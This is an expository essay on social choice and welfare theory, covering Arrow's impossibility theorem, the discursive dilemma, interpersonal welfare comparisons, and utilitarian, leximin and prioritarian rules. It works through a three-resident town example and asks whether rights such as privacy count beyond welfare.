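# Judging whole social states: how individual preferences, welfare and rights are combined, and whether anything is left out

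## What does it mean to judge a whole social state?

To judge a whole social state is to say that a society as a whole is better or worse under one arrangement than another. Governments make such judgements when they compare two tax codes or decide whether to build a dam that would flood a village. Historians make them when they write that a reform left a country better off. The members of a society want different things and fare differently, so the judgement has to combine facts about many people into a single verdict.

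Two fields deal with how to judge a whole social state. Social choice theory, part of both economics and philosophy, uses mathematical models to examine how a procedure can turn individual preferences, votes or levels of welfare into a collective result. Value theory, a branch of moral philosophy, is the study of what makes a state of affairs good. In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, his 1998 Nobel lecture in economics, Amartya Sen asked how anyone can reach "cogent aggregative judgments about the society" when its members' preferences, concerns and predicaments differ so much.

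### States, preferences and welfare

A social state is a complete description of how things stand in a society. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Kenneth Arrow listed what an economist would include: how much of each commodity every person holds, how much labour each person supplies, how much of each resource goes into each kind of production, and how much the society does collectively, from municipal services to "the erection of statues to famous men". Here the description must also include who did what to whom, and how the state came about. Two towns may match on every item in Arrow's list even though the postmaster in one of them reads other people's mail. If the description left this out, the two towns would count as the same social state, and we could not ask whether the postmaster's reading made one of them worse.

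A social ranking orders social states from better to worse for society as a whole, with ties allowed. Boadway and Bruce (1984) want this ranking to be complete (covering every pair of states) and consistent. Consistency chiefly means transitivity, which requires that when *x* matches or beats *y*, and *y* matches or beats *z*, *x* also matches or beats *z*. They add that nobody can rank states without first making value judgements, even if only implicitly.

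Individuals rank states too. A preference is a person's comparison of two states, and Arrow wrote *x R y* for "this person prefers *x* to *y* or is indifferent between them". The person strictly prefers *x* if *x R y* holds and *y R x* does not, and is indifferent if both hold. Arrow put no limit on the reasons behind a preference. One person may rank states by her own consumption, another by his income relative to his neighbours', and a third by how equal incomes are. Arrow called a ranking by one's own consumption "tastes" and a ranking that also reflects one's general standards, such as equity, "values". He conceded that the line between them is blurred, since the pleasure of looking at a neighbour's well-kept lawn is not very different from the pleasure of looking at one's own.

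Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in. Some hold that it is pleasure and the absence of pain, others that it is the satisfaction of desires, and others that it is a list of goods such as health, knowledge and friendship. People often prefer the states in which they have more welfare, but they can also prefer states in which they have less. For example, someone may support a tax because she thinks it is fair, even though she knows it will cost her more than she gains from it. She then prefers a state in which, on most theories, she is worse off.

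Utility is a number that represents either a person's preferences or her welfare, and not saying which causes much confusion. When the numbers represent just a preference ranking, only their order matters, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 50, 1000 describe the same ranking of three states. Numbers that represent welfare may also show, for example, how large a gain is or how one person's level compares with another's.

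### A town of three people

We can use a small example for most of the questions that follow. A town has three residents and could be in any of four states. The numbers give each resident's welfare, always in the same order.

| State | Welfare of the three residents | Does someone secretly open one resident's letters? |
|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 6, 6) | No |
| B | (10, 7, 2) | No |
| C | (6, 6, 6) | Yes |
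| D | (6.1, 6.1, 6.1) | Yes |

The example measures all three residents' welfare on one scale, so it makes sense to say that in a move from A to B the first resident gains 4 units, the second gains 1 and the third loses 4. Comparing one person's welfare level, gain or loss with another's is called an interpersonal comparison. The example assumes that such comparisons are possible, though economists have long argued over whether they are.

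The numbers also include everything that counts as welfare. The victim in state C might find out about her letters and be distressed. Or she might never find out but have a strong wish for privacy, and the correct theory of welfare might count the frustration of that wish as a loss to her, whether or not she notices it. Either way, her 6 already includes the loss, and something else in her life in C makes up for it. A reader who feels that she must be worse off in C than in A is disputing the number, which the example stipulates. It is still an open question whether C is a worse state than A, even though she and everyone else are exactly as well off in C as in A.

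Comparing A with B raises the question of how to combine the welfare of people who gain with that of people who lose. Comparing A with C raises the question of whether anything besides welfare counts, and comparing A with D shows what can follow if it does. Everyone is slightly better off in D, so a person who thinks the opened letters make D the worse state must favour A, where every resident has less welfare.

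### Rules, principles and rights

An aggregation rule takes information about each individual and returns a social ranking. Arrow called such a rule a "social welfare function" when the information consists of preference rankings. The definition is broad enough to include a rule that copies one resident's ranking and disregards the others. It also includes a rule that returns the same social ranking whatever anyone wants, which Arrow linked to the Platonic belief in a social good that exists independently of individual desires.

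There are many possible rules even in very small cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the formula for counting them when a vote is between two options. Three voters who may not abstain can cast their votes in 2³ = 8 ways, and a rule can assign one option, the other, or a tie to each of these combinations, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 different rules. Theorists therefore rarely examine rules one at a time. They set conditions that any acceptable rule should meet and work out which rules, if any, meet them.

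The most widely supported condition is the Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Under this principle, one state is socially better than another if everyone is better off in it or everyone prefers it. In the town, this ranks D above both A and C. A companion condition, Pareto indifference, counts two states as equally good if everyone is indifferent between them. In its welfare form, it ranks A and C as equal. Neither condition ranks A against B, because the third resident loses when the others gain.

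The Pareto principle leaves many practical choices unsettled. Arrow's example was a tax on a single commodity. Under the usual assumptions, a government could abolish the tax, adjust incomes and other taxes, and leave everyone better off. But many different adjustments would do that, each better for some people than for others, and the principle doesn't help choose among them. Arrow also saw no reason for a society to consider only changes that harm no one, unless it treats the status quo as sacred.

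Welfarism is the view that the goodness of a social state depends only on the welfare of the individuals in it. Welfarists can disagree about A and B. A utilitarian, who adds up welfare, prefers B because its total is 19 units against 18 in A, while a welfarist who gives absolute priority to the worst-off resident prefers A. A welfarist can also object to opening letters if the practice lowers welfare by causing fear and mistrust. But if the welfare numbers in A and C are the same once all such effects are counted, a welfarist cannot judge C to be worse than A.

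Many people would still hold it, usually because they think the victim has a right. A right is a claim on others to do something or refrain from it, and it does not lapse merely because they would gain by disregarding it. Philosophers disagree about how rights bear on social states. One view is that respect for a right is part of what makes a state good. Another is that a right limits what people may do, however good the result. On the second view, opening the letters can be wrong even if C is no worse than A.

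Rights also raise the question of whether every preference should count, since other people may have strong wishes about the victim's letters. Arrow acknowledged the common feeling that a person's preferences about what is "none of his business" should not count, but he insisted that deciding which preferences to exclude is itself a value judgement. A man's dislike of factory smoke over his garden has the same form as his distaste for "the existence of heathenism in Central Africa", since each is a preference for one social state over another.

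### Deciding, measuring and judging

People combine information about individuals for several purposes, and a procedure that suits one purpose may suit another badly. These purposes are easy to confuse because the mathematics can be the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that the alternatives in Arrow's framework can be candidates in an election or whole states of a society, and that the same formulas apply to both.

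Voting determines a group's decision. If the three residents vote between A and B, and each votes for the state in which he or she fares better, B wins by two to one. The result doesn't depend on how much each resident gains or loses, so it would be the same whether the third resident's welfare in B were 5.9 or 0. If the second resident cares more about equality than about her own extra unit and votes for A, A wins, though nobody's welfare in either state has changed. A vote can be fair, and can give the losers good reason to accept the result, without showing that the winning state is better. The third resident can consistently accept that B won and think that the town chose the worse state.

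Measurement describes how well off a society is. Total welfare is 18 in A and 19 in B. The number of residents below a poverty line of 5 is zero in A and one in B. Statisticians have many such indices, and commissions seeking alternatives to gross domestic product have added more.

Some indices of inequality include a value judgement as well as a description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* describes a method, dating back to the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm in 1969, that starts with a formula for social welfare and finds the equal distribution that the formula rates exactly as good as the actual, unequal one. Suppose the formula adds up the square roots of the residents' welfare, so that an extra unit counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. State B then rates the same as a town in which everyone has about 5.8. This is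 roughly 8.5 per cent below B's average of 6.33, and that shortfall is the index of inequality. On this formula A, with 6 for everyone, beats B. If the formula simply adds up welfare, the shortfall is zero and B beats A. An index of this kind cannot settle which state is better, because the ranking already depends on the formula chosen to calculate it.

Judging which state is better is the remaining task and the main subject here. The judge may consult votes and indices, and may also consider facts that neither contains, such as the opened letters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen has argued that a planner who ranks states by social desirability may have to know how well off people are compared with one another. Relying only on people's separate preference rankings is easier to defend when the purpose is to hold a vote.

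### A short history

The study of voting and the evaluation of social welfare grew apart and later came back together. In the 1780s two French mathematicians, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, began the formal study of voting. Their contemporary Jeremy Bentham founded classical utilitarianism, which judges the social interest by the sum of individual utilities. Economists from Francis Edgeworth to Arthur Pigou built on it to develop welfare economics, the branch of economics that evaluates policies and institutions. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins and others persuaded the profession that interpersonal comparisons of utility had no scientific basis. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind," Robbins wrote in 1938. (He explained in 1981 that he had meant to clarify the comparisons' status as value judgements, and thought them necessary.) Economists then relied on the Pareto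 principle and on each person's own ranking of states. As Sen points out, this left them with much the same information as a ballot contains, so evaluating societies came to resemble counting votes. Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) treated both tasks in one framework and proved that no rule for aggregating such rankings meets a short list of mild-looking conditions. From 1970, the year of his *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, Sen argued for bringing back richer information about people's lives. He also showed that even a minimal respect for individual rights can conflict with the Pareto principle.

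A separate line of thought, largely unconnected to voting or economics, began with the philosopher G. E. Moore. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. If he was right, a complete account of how good each resident's life is might still leave out some of the town's value.

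## Can people's rankings be combined into one social ranking?

Suppose the town has a vacant plot on which it could build a library, a market or a park. Call the residents Rosa, Sunil and Tess. Each has a perfectly consistent ranking of the three options:

| Resident | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | library | market | park |
| Sunil | market | park | library |
| Tess | park | library | market |

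The obvious way to combine these rankings is to take a majority vote on each pair. Rosa and Tess prefer the library to the market, Rosa and Sunil prefer the market to the park, and Sunil and Tess prefer the park to the library. The majority ranking is therefore a cycle, which violates transitivity, even though each resident's own ranking is transitive. Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. Whichever option the town builds, two of the three residents prefer the same alternative to it. If the town votes on two options and then votes between the winner and the remaining one, the order of the votes determines the result. If it votes first on the library and the market, it ends up with the park, but if it votes first on the market and the park, it ends up with the library.

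It is unclear how common cycles are in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they would be probable in large electorates if every combination of individual rankings were equally likely, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. A defender of majority voting could therefore accept them. Arrow wanted to know whether any other rule could do better.

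### Arrow's theorem

People are numbered from 1 to *n*, and *Rᵢ* is person *i*'s ranking. A profile is a list of everyone's rankings, and an aggregation rule *F* turns each profile into a social ranking *R*. *x Pᵢ y* means that person *i* strictly prefers *x* to *y*, and *x P y* means that society ranks *x* strictly above *y*. The usual modern statement has five conditions.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
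|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings | *F* returns an *R* for every profile of complete, transitive rankings |
| Ordering | The social ranking is complete and transitive | *x R y* or *y R x*; and if *x R y* and *y R z*, then *x R z* |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers one option, society ranks it higher | If *x Pᵢ y* for every *i*, then *x P y* |
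| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two | If every person ranks *x* and *y* the same way in two profiles, then *x R y* in one exactly when *x R y* in the other |
| Non-dictatorship | Nobody's strict preferences always prevail | There is no *i* such that, in every profile and for every *x* and *y*, *x Pᵢ y* implies *x P y* |

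Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs meets all of them except ordering. A rule that copies Rosa's ranking meets all of them except non-dictatorship. Rosa would be a "dictator" only in a formal sense, since she need not have any power or even know about the rule.

The proof uses decisive groups. A group *G* is decisive over *x* against *y* if society ranks *x* above *y* whenever every member of *G* does, whatever everyone else prefers. By weak Pareto, the group of all *n* people is decisive over every pair. The proof shows that this group can be reduced step by step to one person while remaining decisive.

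The proof begins by showing that if a group *G* can decide how society ranks one pair of options, it can decide every pair. Suppose society ranks *x* above *y* when everyone in *G* prefers *x* and everyone outside *G* prefers *y*. Now add a third option, *z*. Suppose everyone in *G* ranks *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*, while everyone outside *G* ranks *y* above both *x* and *z* and orders *x* and *z* however they like.

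- Society ranks *x* above *y*, because of what we supposed about *G*.
- Society ranks *y* above *z*, by weak Pareto, because everyone does.
- Society therefore ranks *x* above *z*, by transitivity.
- By independence, only people's rankings of *x* and *z* can matter to this last result. The outsiders were free to rank that pair in any way, so *G* is decisive over *x* against *z*.

A similar profile shows that *G* is decisive over *z* against *y*. In this profile, *G* ranks *z* above *x* and *x* above *y*, while everyone outside *G* ranks *x* below both *y* and *z*. Repeating the two steps extends the result to every pair of options.

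The next step is to show that any decisive group with at least two members contains a smaller decisive group. Suppose Rosa and Sunil are decisive together, and the residents have the rankings from the vacant plot example. Both prefer the market to the park, so society must rank the market above the park. If society ranks the library above the park, Rosa has prevailed alone, since Sunil and Tess both prefer the park. By the earlier argument about spreading power, she is then decisive over every pair of options. If society does not rank the library above the park, the park is at least as good as the library, so the market, which is better than the park, must also be better than the library. Only Sunil prefers the market to the library, so he has prevailed alone and is decisive over every pair. For a larger society, split the decisive group into two parts, give one part Rosa's ranking and the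 other Sunil's, and give everyone outside the group Tess's. One of the parts is always decisive, so in a finite population repeated splitting ends with a single decisive person.

Rosa wins one comparison in one profile, and independence turns that into a general power to win it, because the result can't depend on where people placed the other options.

### What the theorem shows about social good

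For voting, the theorem means that every procedure based on ranked ballots violates at least one of the conditions in some possible election with three or more options. It doesn't show how often a given procedure does so. The political scientist William Riker took the theorem as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible, which goes too far if the worry is about actual elections.

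For judgements of social good, Arrow's theorem applies only to a judge who relies solely on people's rankings. It does not show that no social state is really better than another, or that nobody can rank states consistently. In *Individual and Social Welfare*, the economist Pearce (2021) gives an example of how little such a judge knows. Four of five kindergarten children prefer *x* to *y*, and the fifth prefers *y*. With only that information, *x* looks better. The judge then learns that the four children would each get 1,001 toys under *x* and 1,000 under *y*, while the fifth has an illness that would kill her under *x* but be cured under *y*. No child's ranking has changed, but almost anyone would now choose *y*. Arrow's theorem does not apply to a choice between only two options, and independence excludes nothing here, so the difficulty is that the rankings alone gave too little information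 for the judgement.

The economist Paul Samuelson objected to the theorem on other grounds. He argued that a society has only one profile, the preferences its members actually have, so it doesn't matter how its ranking would change under preferences that nobody holds. In 1976 other economists answered with impossibility theorems for a single profile. In place of independence they assumed neutrality, which requires that if two pairs of options divide people in the same way, society ranks both pairs in the same way. Samuelson responded with a case in which one person has 100 chocolates and another has none. Suppose a judge thinks it an improvement to give one chocolate to the second person. The recipient favours the move and the giver opposes it. Neutrality then commits the judge to taking the giver's last chocolate as well, when the recipient already has 99, because the two people divide in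 the same way. Anyone who cares about distribution has reason to reject neutrality, so the single-profile theorems are weak evidence against ranking social states.

### Restricting preferences, or expecting less of the ranking

Combining rankings would be easier if some profiles never arose. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be placed along a line, as tax rates can, so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting never produces a cycle when preferences are single-peaked. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite option beats or ties with every other.

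The rankings of library, market and park are not single-peaked on any line. If they were, the middle option would be nobody's worst, but each of the three is somebody's worst. Morreau (2014) makes this point about Condorcet's profile in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. Some political theorists hope that discussion leads people to see an issue along a shared dimension. Surveys of participants before and after organised deliberation are consistent with this idea, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it needs more testing.

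Deliberation is unlikely to help much when the question is who gets what. Suppose the town must choose among three states, in which its three residents' welfare is (12, 6, 0), (0, 12, 6) or (6, 0, 12), and each resident prefers to have more. Two of the three prefer the second state to the first, two prefer the third to the second, and two prefer the first to the third. Majority preference therefore forms a cycle, and selfish preferences over a fixed total are enough to produce it. Distribution is a large part of what makes social states hard to compare, so a theory of social good has to allow for such preferences.

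Another option is to give up completeness. A rule could rank two states only when everyone agrees, but it would then leave A and B from the earlier example unranked, just as the Pareto principle does. A rule could instead keep completeness by calling two states tied unless everyone strictly prefers the same one, but ties would then not be transitive. If residents prefer the states in which they have more welfare, B = (10, 7, 2) ties with both A = (6, 6, 6) and D = (6.1, 6.1, 6.1), yet D ranks above A.

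This relaxation has another drawback. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that if strict social preference must be transitive but ties need not be, every rule that meets Arrow's other requirements gives power to an oligarchy. The members of the oligarchy decide the ranking whenever they agree, and if any one of them prefers one state to another, society cannot rank the second above the first. In the rule just described, everyone belongs to the oligarchy, so even a slight preference is enough for a veto. For example, B only ties with a state in which the residents have (1, 1, 2.1), because the third resident prefers that state by a tenth of a unit.

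### Weakening independence

Ordinary elections regularly violate the remaining condition, independence. Suppose 34 per cent of voters rank *x* above *y* above *z*, 33 per cent rank *y* above *z* above *x*, and 33 per cent rank *z* above *y* above *x*. Under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, *x* wins. If the supporters of *z* move *y* to the top of their lists, *y* wins with 66 per cent, though no voter has changed how they rank *x* against *y*.

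Arrow defended independence by imagining that a candidate dies after the voters have handed in their ranked lists. He argued that the officials should strike out the dead candidate's name and go by the order of the rest. Pearce disagrees. He argues that if the dead candidate had won, the way voters placed the survivors relative to her is still evidence about how they feel about the survivors. He also uses the biblical judgement of Solomon, an example he got from the economist Piotr Dworczak. Two women claim a baby, and each would rather have the baby herself than see the other get it. Solomon can't identify the mother from their rankings of those two outcomes, but he can from where each woman ranks a third option, cutting the baby in half, which the real mother ranks last.

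Pearce builds a general argument on the same thought. Pearce considers an impartial observer who assigns probabilities to what each social state would be like for each person and updates them when she learns people's rankings. She respects unanimous preferences and gives nobody special treatment. Her social rankings then meet all of Arrow's conditions except independence, so by his theorem they must violate it. Pearce concludes that rationality requires the observer to violate independence.

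The argument is sound for an observer of this kind, but it shows only that she will use the excluded information somewhere. Pearce calls this information always useful, which suggests that it matters to every comparison, but the argument doesn't show that. It also leaves open how she should use the information. One idea is that if a person ranks many options between *x* and *y*, the gap between them is probably large. Sen was wary of this because many options can fall within a small gap and none within a large one.

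Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, propose a more disciplined way to use the extra information. They take Pearce's five children and add four options, *z₁* to *z₄*. In *z₁* the first child dies and all the others get 1,001 toys, in *z₂*, the second child dies, and so on. None of these options is available, but all are conceivable. Peitler and Schlag also assume that the children can rank lotteries. If a child finds *y* exactly as good as a 99.9 per cent chance of her best option and a 0.1 per cent chance of her worst, then *y* has a utility of 0.999 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Using that figure for illustration, the utilities are:

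| Child | *x* | *y* | *z₁* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Sum | 4 | 4.995 | 4 |

One toy makes almost no difference to the first four children compared with the possibility of their own deaths, so *y* ranks higher. Under the independence condition, a judge may not use this context.

Peitler and Schlag also find an assumption in Arrow's framework that he never listed as a condition. As they read Arrow, independence means that a choice from the menu, the set of options actually available, must not depend on preferences about options outside it. Arrow also assumed that one social ranking serves for every menu, so that removing an option never changes the ranking of those that remain. They call this menu independence. It can fail for good reasons even in one person's choices. In an example of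 Sen's, a polite guest may leave the last apple in a bowl but take one if there are two. What counts as fair to several people may likewise depend on which other options were available.

They therefore weaken one of these two conditions at a time. In both versions they require the social ranking to follow the standard axioms for rational choice among lotteries, treat people anonymously, and rank one option above another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. The weakened condition applies only to "comparable" options. An option is comparable to a set of others if each person finds it as good as some lottery over that set. In effect, nobody finds it better than the best of the others or worse than the worst, so adding it doesn't widen the range between anyone's best and worst options.

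If the set of possible options is large enough (2*n* + 4 for *n* people suffices), only one rule meets each list of requirements. Both rules add up normalised utilities. If *vᵢ* is any utility function that represents person *i*'s preferences over lotteries, the social value of option *a* is

W(*a*) = Σᵢ [*vᵢ*(*a*) − min *vᵢ*] / [max *vᵢ* − min *vᵢ*],

where a person who is indifferent among all the options counts as zero. When Peitler and Schlag keep independence and weaken menu independence, the minimum and maximum range over the menu. When they keep menu independence and weaken independence, the minimum and maximum range over everything possible. A theorem of John Harsanyi's already makes social utility a weighted sum of individual utilities under such axioms, so what remains is to show that the weights are equal. For this they imagine one option per person, best for that person and worst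 for everybody else. The axioms force these options to tie, and they can tie only if every person's 0-to-1 scale has the same weight.

The two rules give different results for the children. If the menu is just *x* and *y*, the first rule gives *x* a score of 1 from each of four children and *y* a score of 1 from the fifth, so *x* wins by four to one. On a menu of two options, this rule is a majority vote. Under the second rule, which also counts *z₁* to *z₄*, *y* wins. Peitler and Schlag recommend the first rule for bargaining and the second for public policy, but the second requires first deciding what counts as possible. They concede that a planner who is allowed to tailor the context to the case could justify almost any choice.

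### Is the 0-to-1 scale a fair comparison?

Normalising utilities in this way gives each person's move from worst to best the same weight, which can reverse a ranking based on dollar totals. In one of Peitler and Schlag's applications, a monopolist with no production costs can charge students $20 and adults $35, unless the law makes it charge everyone $30. Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay. The law would cut the students' surplus from $10,000 to $2,500 and raise the adults' from $61,250 to $80,000, so the dollar total would rise. If each group's surplus is instead measured as a share of what it would be at a price of zero, the students fall from 0.25 to about 0.06 and the adults rise from 0.25 to about 0.33. If the groups are equally large, the law lowers the normalised total and so ranks below letting the monopolist charge different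 prices.

This is arguably fair, because each person has the same overall influence on the result and nobody gets extra weight for having strong feelings, or for claiming to have them. That is a reasonable principle for sharing out influence, but as a comparison of welfare it assumes that everyone has equally much at stake between their best and worst options, which may be false. Pearce suggests that the sick child might be so depressed that she scarcely prefers life to death, yet her scale would still run from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that comparisons anchored to people's most and least preferred options face the problems of expensive tastes and adaptive preferences. For example, someone who has learned to want very little can score close to 1 in miserable conditions.

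The axioms do not establish whether the stakes really are equal. The planner sees only preferences and must treat people anonymously, so evidence that one person has more to lose cannot affect the ranking. For a judge of social good, the 0-to-1 scale is best regarded as a convention with an egalitarian rationale. A judge with independent evidence about how well people's lives go has no reason to use it, although using that evidence requires another kind of interpersonal comparison.

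### From rankings to judgements

People who assess a society also have beliefs about it, and combining those beliefs, as courts and commissions must, raises a similar problem even when each question has a yes-or-no answer. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in 1986 using a court of three judges. Let *p* be the proposition that a contract barred the defendant from doing a certain thing, and *q* the proposition that he did it. He is liable if and only if both are true.

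| Judge | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts *p*, accepts *q* and rejects "*p* and *q*". The defendant loses if the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion, but wins if it votes directly on liability. The philosopher Philip Pettit called this the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that forms views on logically connected questions. A commission could face it if its members agreed that a reform improved the country if and only if it reduced poverty and violated nobody's rights, but disagreed about whether it met each condition.

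The Condorcet cycle has the same structure. If *p* means "the library is better than the market", *q* means "the market is better than the park", and the last column means "the library is better than the park", then Rosa, Sunil and Tess give the answers in the table. Transitivity replaces the legal rule.

Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that changing the voting threshold or using another formula doesn't remove the difficulty. They required a rule to accept any consistent set of individual judgements, treat members alike and always give a complete and consistent set of group judgements. They also required the group's judgement on each proposition to depend only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. No rule meets all these requirements when the propositions include *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy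 explains, a later and more general theorem of this type has Arrow's theorem for strict rankings as a special case.

A group can avoid the problem by dropping one of the requirements. The court could accept only what more than two thirds of its judges accept. This would keep its judgements consistent, but in this case it would reach no judgement on anything. It could take the questions in a fixed order and let earlier answers bind later ones, but then the order can decide the case. Or it could vote only on *p* and *q* and infer the rest, as a court that must give reasons might prefer. It would then find the defendant liable although two of its three judges believe he is not. The court's view on liability would still depend entirely on what its members think, but nobody could work it out from their views on liability alone.

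## What changes when people's welfare can be compared?

Arrow's theorem and most of the replies to it start from people's rankings. In 1970 Sen started instead from welfare functions. Each person has a function that gives a number to every social state, and an aggregation rule turns everyone's functions into a social ranking. In the town example, Rosa, Sunil and Tess each have a welfare of 6 in state A, and 10, 7 and 2 respectively in state B. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that using richer information of this sort is the most promising way to escape Arrow's conclusion.

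Some differences between welfare numbers may come only from the choice of scale, just as the same length is 10 in inches and 25.4 in centimetres. Sen therefore specified which changes to the numbers leave the welfare information the same, and required a rule to give the same social ranking before and after any such change. If few comparisons between people are meaningful, many changes leave the information the same, so few rules meet this requirement.

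### From no comparisons to ratios

Suppose first that nothing can be compared between people. If only the order of each person's numbers means anything, Arrow's theorem applies. Sen proved that it still applies when the sizes of one person's gains and losses can be compared with each other, so that Tess's loss in moving from A to B could be, say, twice some other loss of hers. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) explains that comparing two gains takes at least three measurements, while independence allows a rule only two per person, one for each state it is ranking. If Tess's scale has no fixed unit or starting point, her 6 and 2 can be rescaled to 6 and 5.9, so only their order means anything.

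Suppose we can compare levels of welfare, so we can say that Tess in B is worse off than Sunil in A. A rule can then rank states by the welfare of whoever is worst off, which economists call maximin. If the worst-off people are equally well off in two states, a variant called leximin compares the second worst off, then the third, and so on. The philosopher John Rawls endorsed a principle of this form, although he applied it to "primary goods" such as income, not to welfare.

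d'Aspremont and Gevers showed which conditions single out leximin. The rule must satisfy independence and use nothing but levels. It must satisfy strong Pareto, which adds to Pareto indifference that a state is better if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. It must be anonymous, so that swapping people's names changes nothing. People who are equally well off in both states must not affect the ranking. Finally, the rule must not always side with the best off.

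These conditions lead to an extreme rule because levels don't show how large a gain is. Suppose that in one conflict a person would rise from 2 to 3 while a better-off person would fall from 1,000 to 50. In another, the worse-off person would rise from 2 to 902 while the better-off person would fall from 904 to 903. The four levels come in the same order in both conflicts, so the rule must favor the same person in both. Either the worse-off person wins every conflict of this form or the better-off person does, and the last condition rules out the better-off person always winning. The worst-off person then also prevails against any number of better-off people.

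If differences in welfare can be compared between people but levels cannot, the rule must be the utilitarian sum. D'Aspremont and Gevers derived this using only independence, strong Pareto, anonymity and the requirement that the ranking stay the same when any person's scale gets a new starting point or when everyone's unit changes by the same factor. We can follow the argument by comparing B, which has welfare levels (10, 7, 2), with a state that has the same total, (7, 6, 6).

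- Anonymity allows us to put each list in ascending order, which gives (2, 7, 10) and (6, 6, 7).
- Starting points don't matter, so we can subtract the smaller number in each position from both lists. Subtracting 2, 6 and 7 leaves (0, 1, 3) and (4, 0, 0).
- Reordering gives (0, 1, 3) and (0, 0, 4). Subtracting 0, 0 and 3 leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).
- These are the same list in a different order, so they tie, and the two original states tie as well.

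By strong Pareto, (7, 6, 6) is better than A's (6, 6, 6), so B is better than A. The same procedure works for any two lists with equal totals. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, by d'Aspremont and Mongin, gives a version of Harsanyi's argument from choice under risk that reaches the same sum.

Another rule is possible when we can compare proportional changes in people's welfare but not absolute ones. Suppose everyone's welfare is positive and zero has a fixed meaning, but each person's scale may have its own unit. We can't then say that Rosa's gain of 4 equals Tess's loss of 4, but we can say that Rosa's welfare rises by two thirds while Tess's falls by two thirds. By the argument just given, with division in place of subtraction, a rule that meets independence, strong Pareto and anonymity must compare the products of people's welfare, so a doubling for one person cancels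 a halving for another. The fixed zero is essential, because d'Aspremont and Gevers showed that if people's scales share a starting point that could lie anywhere, and each person has a separate unit, Arrow's result holds again.

| Rule | What it compares between people | A | B | Better state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest welfare (maximin, leximin) | Levels | 6 | 2 | A |
| Sum | Differences | 18 | 19 | B |
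| Product | Ratios | 216 | 140 | A |

All these rules meet Arrow's conditions, though the product rule does so only as long as welfare stays positive. Meeting the conditions does little to show that a rule is good, because some crude rules meet them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a head-count rule, which ranks states higher when fewer people have welfare below zero and breaks ties by one fixed person's ranking. It requires only that we can tell who is below zero. Comparing people's welfare removes the impossibility, but we still have to choose among the rules on moral grounds.

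### Giving priority to the worse off

Many people find the sum too indifferent to distribution and leximin too extreme. Maximising the sum does favour some kinds of equality. If an extra pound adds less to welfare the more money a person has, then moving money from rich to poor raises the total. But Sen objects that utilitarianism would give a smaller share to someone who gets less welfare from any given income, perhaps because of a disability. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002), in *In Defense of Welfarism*, reply that utilitarianism is concerned with the needs of sick and disabled people. Both claims can be true, because a utilitarian will spend heavily on an illness that money relieves but give less to someone whose condition makes money less useful to them.

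Prioritarianism is a middle position. It applies a concave function, one that rises more and more slowly, to each person's welfare and then adds up the results, so an extra unit of welfare counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. The square-root formula used earlier to measure inequality is one such rule, and it ranks A above B. A less sharply curved function could rank B above A.

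The rule needs more information than comparisons of welfare levels and differences. If we add 10 to every number in the town, A becomes (16, 16, 16) and B becomes (20, 17, 12). Those comparisons stay the same, but the square roots now sum to 12 in A and about 12.06 in B, so the verdict reverses. A prioritarian must therefore hold that zero welfare has a definite meaning, perhaps as the level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. In *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) find that if welfare can be negative and its unit is arbitrary, a rule of this type can be averse to inequality at every level only if it adds up welfare as a utilitarian would but gives extra weight to amounts below zero.

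In 1978, Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers assumed that both levels and differences of welfare can be compared, but that welfare has no meaningful zero. Keeping the conditions used above to single out leximin, they proved that the only rules left are leximin and rules that follow the utilitarian sum whenever totals differ. Anyone who wants a compromise between them must either claim to know where zero lies or allow unaffected people to influence the ranking.

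### Can anyone make these comparisons?

Arrow excluded comparisons between people because he thought they were meaningless. Pearce blames the influence of logical positivism, a philosophical movement that tied meaning to what observation can test, and argues that its unreflective use greatly harmed welfare economics. Sen cites the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that people could hardly understand anyone else's mind without comparing it with their own. This argument supports rough comparisons, but doesn't show that anyone could assign Rosa exactly 10 and Sunil exactly 7.

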